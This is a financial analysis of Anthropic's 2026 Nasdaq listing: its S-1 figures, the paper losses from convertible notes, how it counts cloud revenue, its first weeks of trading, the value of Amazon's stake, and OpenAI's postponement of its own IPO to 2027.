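Jassy told investors that Amazon could afford the plan and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. AWS's high operating margin supports the first claim for now. But by the end of September, Amazon had spent about $172 billion of the $220 billion planned for 2026. To stay within the plan, it would have to cut fourth-quarter spending to about $48 billion, more than a third below the third quarter, and then increase it again in 2027.

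## The stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for IPOs when Amazon and Anthropic announced their deal on 20 April 2026, but neither had filed for one. Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported on 27 March, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic might list as early as October and had held early talks with Wall Street banks. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were the likely candidates for leading roles in both companies' listings.

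OpenAI at one point aimed to list in the autumn of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Amazon's February agreement, a public document, set out what would happen to $35 billion of Amazon's investment if OpenAI listed. OpenAI was then worth more than twice as much as Anthropic, based on each company's latest funding round. Eight months later, Anthropic is a public company and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

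### What the Amazon deal did for Anthropic's case

A company going public has to convince investors that it can keep growing. Anthropic's weak point in April was that it didn't have enough chips to meet demand for Claude. The Amazon deal is due to provide nearly 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of the year, and gives Anthropic access to up to 4 more gigawatts.

The cash mattered less, because Amazon's $5 billion, and even the full $25 billion, is small next to the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May and the more than $100 billion it raised in November. Amazon's reputation also helped, because cautious investors could see that the largest cloud company was selling Claude to its own customers. But Amazon had committed twice as much money to OpenAI two months earlier, so its support did not single Anthropic out as the likely winner.

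The deal also added to the risks that Anthropic had to describe to investors. Its $110 billion minimum is part of a much larger set of fixed bills. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, a Korean analysis of the listing, puts the computing commitments that Anthropic can't cancel at $498 billion, out of $657 billion in the October filing. That is 7.3 times its third-quarter revenue scaled up to a year. (The total grew to $895.4 billion in November, as Anthropic signed and disclosed more contracts.)

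Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which it told investors "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", EconoTimes reported. The research firm PitchBook (2026) warned that if Amazon or Google became less committed after the IPO, Anthropic could lose revenue and the support of a major shareholder at the same time. This is a fair concern, but if Amazon made Claude harder to buy on AWS, it would also lose fees, put its largest contracts at risk and lower the value of its shares in Anthropic.

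### From the $965 billion round to the S-1

Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round at the end of May, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. The valuation put Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

Some of the $65 billion did not reflect new confidence in Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* counts $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, including $5 billion from Amazon, and lists the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the other investors. But most of the money came from elsewhere. Forge's *Anthropic stock* names investment firms such as Altimeter and Baillie Gifford, which don't sell Anthropic computing and had no obvious reason to overpay.

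The Amazon deal probably explains little of the jump in Anthropic's valuation from $350 billion in April. Investors had been offering to invest at a valuation of more than $800 billion before Amazon announced the deal, and Anthropic's sales were growing extremely fast.

On 1 June, days after the round, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. A company that files this way can answer the regulator's questions in private and only has to publish the document shortly before it starts selling shares. It can also still decide not to list, and Anthropic described the filing as an option to go public rather than a decision to do so. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had chosen Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to lead the offering, with JPMorgan also working on it.

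A federal court in California removed one problem for Anthropic on 27 August, when it ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company by labelling it a supply chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. The table uses the figures Rijo took from the two versions. The first-quarter numbers are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

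| 2026 | Revenue | Growth from the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue for the first half was $16.3 billion. By the third quarter, its revenue was more than twelve times what it had been a year before, and more than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the previous twelve months. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

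Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, although 47 percent in three months is still extraordinary for a company of this size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown partly to Claude models that users disliked and a strong release from OpenAI, and expected growth to pick up again. The chip shortage may also have contributed. The operating loss makes the underlying business look worse than it is because it includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a charitable donation-matching program.

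### Why Anthropic lost $80.7 billion on paper

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Its operating loss was only $0.7 billion. Most of the difference came from the convertible notes it had sold to investors, including Amazon.

Suppose Finch, the invented developer from earlier, borrows $1 billion through a note that its lender can exchange for 10 million shares. When Finch signs, the shares are worth $100 each, or $1 billion in total. Two years later they are worth $500 each, so the lender can claim $5 billion of stock, and Finch has to raise the debt on its books from $1 billion to $5 billion. Finch records the $4 billion increase as a loss, although it has paid out no money and its business has done very well.

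When the lender exchanges the note for shares, the debt disappears from Finch's accounts, and Finch never pays the $5 billion in cash. The lender gets a larger part of the company than $1 billion would buy at the new price. This leaves the other shareholders with a smaller part, but they agreed to that when Finch signed the note.

Anthropic's loss was also mostly non-cash, but much larger. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, puts the non-cash adjustments on convertible instruments at $72.4 billion, or 90 percent of the net loss. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. A draft prospectus showed a similar pattern for 2025, when an accounting charge made up $34 billion of a $42 billion loss, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

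These losses may continue now that Anthropic is public. Its shares have risen well above the roughly $71 at which it valued Amazon's notes at the end of September. If those notes are still outstanding on 31 December and the price holds, Anthropic will have to report another very large loss for the fourth quarter because of the rise in its share price.

### Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's

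Investors comparing Anthropic and OpenAI also had to account for a difference in how the two companies count sales. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI has usually counted only the part it receives.

Say a bank spends $100 on an AI model through a cloud company, and the cloud company keeps $20 (an invented figure). A developer that counts the full sale reports $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while one that counts only its own share reports $80 of revenue and no such expense. Both have $80 left to pay for chips and staff, but the first appears to be 25 percent larger. Before the S-1 came out, Allocations, which helps investors buy into private companies, warned that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, then $47 billion, might not be comparable with its competitors' because of this difference.

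Anthropic can argue for counting the full amount customers pay through cloud marketplaces as revenue, since it generally signs the contract with the customer and pays the cloud company a fee. Leaving out those fees would probably lower its reported revenue only modestly. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $14.6 billion, came through cloud marketplaces. Total revenue would be 4.4 percent lower if the cloud companies kept 10 percent of that amount, and 8.8 percent lower if they kept 20 percent.

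The adjustment could be much larger for OpenAI. When a cloud company sells a model as part of its own service and passes on only a share of the money, the developer may receive $20 of every $100 customers spend. Counting the full sale would multiply that part of the developer's revenue by five. Comparing the two companies' headline figures can therefore make Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is when measured by customer spending.

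Counting the cloud providers' fees as revenue also makes Anthropic look cheaper as a multiple of revenue. It doesn't change profit or cash, which will be better measures for comparing Anthropic and OpenAI once OpenAI publishes its accounts.

### Pricing at $83

On 10 November Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Demand exceeded that offer. According to Liverance's *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (2026), Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on the evening of 18 November and increased the number to 980 million, raising $81.3 billion in the largest IPO on record.

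The final amount was higher still, at $93.5 billion, based on the $83 share price and Lee's figure of 1.127 billion shares sold. That share count is exactly 15 percent more than 980 million, so the banks seem to have used their full option to buy extra shares. A small part of the money probably went to existing shareholders who sold shares, as originally planned.

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately at the IPO price to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of many of the world's advanced chips. Each sells computing or chips, or makes chips for companies that do. Anthropic was therefore still raising money from its supply chain even though it could sell shares to the public. The public offering was more than three times as large, which shows that investors other than suppliers were also willing to finance Anthropic.

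Amazon was not among the private buyers, possibly because of the cap on its ownership. New shares would have taken it further above 12 percent.

Anthropic's IPO price was 41 percent higher than the price Series H investors paid in May, which was $589.01 a share, or $58.90 after a ten-for-one split. The IPO price valued the company at almost $1.1 trillion, counting the 13.1 billion shares that existed after the offering. This total is only 13 percent above the May valuation of $965 billion because the two valuations count different shares. At $58.90 a share, $965 billion corresponds to about 16.4 billion shares, so the May valuation must have included shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. Anthropic's value was about $1.5 trillion by Lee's figures when promised shares are counted.

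### The first two weeks of trading

Anthropic's stock began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. It opened at $111.50 and reached $115.10, but closed at $97.17. By shortly after midday, investors had traded 312 million shares, nearly a third of the 980 million in the offering, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*.

The shares then dropped quickly. They closed at $88.30 the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and fell below the IPO price the following week. They recovered just as fast. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports a 15.9 percent gain on 30 November alone. On 3 December the shares reached an intraday record of $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).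 The German report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) gives a price of about $121 for that day.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic share price | Compared with $83 | Value of Amazon's 1.92 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, IPO price | $83.00 | | $159 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | $214 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | $187 billion |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% | $170 billion |
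| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% | $142 billion |
| 25 November, close | $82.79 | −0.3% | $159 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | $204 billion |
| 2 December, close | $111.78 | +35% | $215 billion |
| 3 December | about $121 | +46% | $232 billion |

Nothing Anthropic has published about its business explains why its stock fell by a third and then rose by nearly two thirds. Technology stocks in general had been falling in November, which accounts for part of the drop. A shortage of tradable shares probably made the swings larger. The public offering covered only 8.6 percent of Anthropic's stock, and most other holders are barred from selling by a lock-up, so a fairly small group of investors can move the share price.

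Lee expects up to 303 million more shares to become available for sale in the first release on 15 December, equal to 27 percent of those sold in the IPO. MarketWatch warned that billions more will follow over the next year. Funds that copy the Nasdaq-100 could buy some of them, because Anthropic is about to join the index, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), another German report. At $121 a share, Anthropic is valued at about 23 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so shareholders are paying for several more years of very fast growth.

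### What Amazon's stake is worth

At the IPO price, Amazon's result looks like this:

1.92 billion shares × $83 = $159 billion

$159 billion − $18 billion invested = a paper gain of $141 billion

Amazon's investment had therefore grown almost ninefold. Liverance calculates that the stake was worth about $15 per Amazon share, or 5.5 percent of Amazon's market value, and that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the stake's value by about $1.9 billion. Between the late November low and the 3 December high, the stake gained about $95 billion, more than Amazon's operating income of $79.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

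Most of the gain came from Amazon's investments before 2026. Existing Anthropic shares were worth about $385 billion after the April deal and $900 billion just before Series H, so Amazon probably paid around $25 a share in April, adjusted for the split. At that price, its $5 billion would have bought about 200 million shares, worth roughly $16 billion at the IPO price. The $5 billion it invested in Series H bought about 85 million shares, worth $7 billion. Together, the two 2026 investments gained about $13 billion, less than a tenth of the $141 billion.

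The $159 billion figure probably leaves out a large part of Amazon's investment in Anthropic. At the end of September, Amazon valued that investment at $238.7 billion, using share prices below $83. A higher share price can't have cut the investment's value by a third, so the 1.92 billion shares can't be the whole investment.

Amazon's notes are the likely explanation. At the per-share values that Cape Fear Advisors calculated, Amazon's preferred shares and notes together represented about 3.5 billion common shares in September. That leaves about 1.6 billion shares unaccounted for after the listing, which most likely belong to the older notes that the ownership cap kept from converting. This fits an earlier figure from Nolan, who put Amazon's investment at about $74 billion on 31 March. Anthropic's latest valuation was then $380 billion, which implies a claim on 19 or 20 percent of the company.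 The 3.5 billion shares are now about 19 percent of Anthropic's stock if promised shares are included.

| | At $83 | At $121 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 billion shares | $159 billion | $232 billion |
| About 3.5 billion shares, if the remaining notes convert | $289 billion | $421 billion |

The usual comparison of $159 billion with $18 billion therefore understates how well Amazon did, because the $18 billion includes about $6 billion that Amazon lent through the remaining notes, while the $159 billion excludes their value. The bottom row is an estimate that depends on Amazon eventually being able to convert the notes into shares on the terms assumed in its own valuation.

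Amazon's stock rose 3.8 percent on 18 November, adding about $107 billion to its market value, but Anthropic's pricing can explain very little of that. Anthropic announced the price after the market closed. Investors already expected at least $78 a share that day, and even the full $5 between $78 and the final price added less than $10 billion to the value of Amazon's 1.92 billion Anthropic shares.

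The share price at the end of December will matter more for Amazon's reported profit. Amazon valued its preferred shares at $92.5 billion in September because it had to use the price from Series H. At $121 a share, they would be worth about $198 billion. If the price holds, Amazon will probably report a pre-tax gain of more than $100 billion for the quarter, its largest yet on Anthropic.

### The limits on selling and on influence

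Amazon has said it is keeping its Anthropic shares. It holds 1.92 billion, 1.7 times as many as Anthropic sold in its IPO, so it would have trouble selling many of them quickly. Even a plan to sell gradually could push the price down, because other shareholders would expect more sales to follow.

Amazon would also owe tax on a sale. At the 23 percent rate used earlier for its investment gains, selling all 1.92 billion shares at $83 would raise $159 billion and leave about $127 billion after tax. Only the after-tax amount would be available for data centers, but it would still cover more than half a year of Amazon's planned capital expenditure.

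Borrowing is the more practical way to get cash from the stake. Banks and bond investors may lend to Amazon at lower interest rates if they know it could sell the valuable stake in an emergency. The stake would offer the least protection in an AI slump, when Amazon would be most likely to need it.

The listing gave Amazon no more say in how Anthropic operates, because Amazon's Anthropic shares still generally carry no votes. If Amazon sold them to an outside buyer, the buyer would get votes but could not take control from the founders and the trust.

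Amazon's influence comes from its other roles. It supplies chips that Anthropic needs, distributes Claude and has up to $15 billion left to invest. Since the IPO, however, Anthropic can raise money from public investors when market conditions allow, so Amazon's remaining $15 billion matters less to it than it did in April.

### OpenAI postpones its listing to 2027

OpenAI filed a confidential draft on 8 June, a week after Anthropic. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

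The plan began to slip within weeks. Dina (2026) reported on 29 June that OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO to 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. By mid-July, Quartz was describing the delay as settled.

Altman confirmed the delay in September but gave a different reason. Asked about timing in an interview with Fortune, he said "I would say not 2026" and talked about what safety and alignment would require, and how the industry and governments could work together (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) noted that fears about catastrophic AI had grown in the days before the interview.

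Safety fears may well have strengthened the case for waiting, but they can't be the whole explanation, since the reports of a delay came more than two months before those fears peaked. Valuation is a plausible second reason. In June, OpenAI would have listed at a lower valuation than Anthropic, a smaller rival it had long led.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI is still private. Altman last gave a timetable for its IPO in September, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) described it as a window rather than a date. OpenAI has not published an S-1, so investors can't yet compare its accounts with Anthropic's.

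Amazon finished paying the conditional $35 billion in July, so the delay no longer affects that obligation. The outcome still matters for the shares Amazon bought.

| What OpenAI might do | If Amazon had not yet paid the $35 billion | Now that Amazon has paid |
|---|---|---|
| List in 2027 at a higher value | Amazon would have had to buy the remaining shares at the February price, and would have made an immediate gain | Amazon makes the same gain, and can sell after a lock-up |
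| List in 2027 at a lower value | Amazon would have had to pay more than the shares were worth | Amazon already owns the shares and takes the same loss |
| Stay private beyond 2028 | The commitment would have expired, unless OpenAI reached its other milestone | Amazon keeps $50 billion of shares with no public market for them |

Only the last row shows a real disadvantage to paying early. By waiting, Amazon could have kept the right to buy at the February price for as long as OpenAI stayed private, and might have avoided paying at all if OpenAI had never listed. It gave up that protection in July, when reports of an IPO delay to 2027 were already public. Amazon therefore probably did not pay early because it believed an IPO was about to force the payment.

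Amazon's possible profit from an OpenAI listing is small compared with its gain on Anthropic. Amazon paid about $688 a share for roughly 73 million OpenAI shares. If OpenAI listed at the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted, and issued no more shares before then, Amazon's $50 billion investment would be worth about $59 billion. By 3 December, the Anthropic shares Amazon bought in April were worth almost five times their cost. To do as well, the OpenAI stake would have to be worth about $240 billion, which would value OpenAI at around $4.1 trillion.
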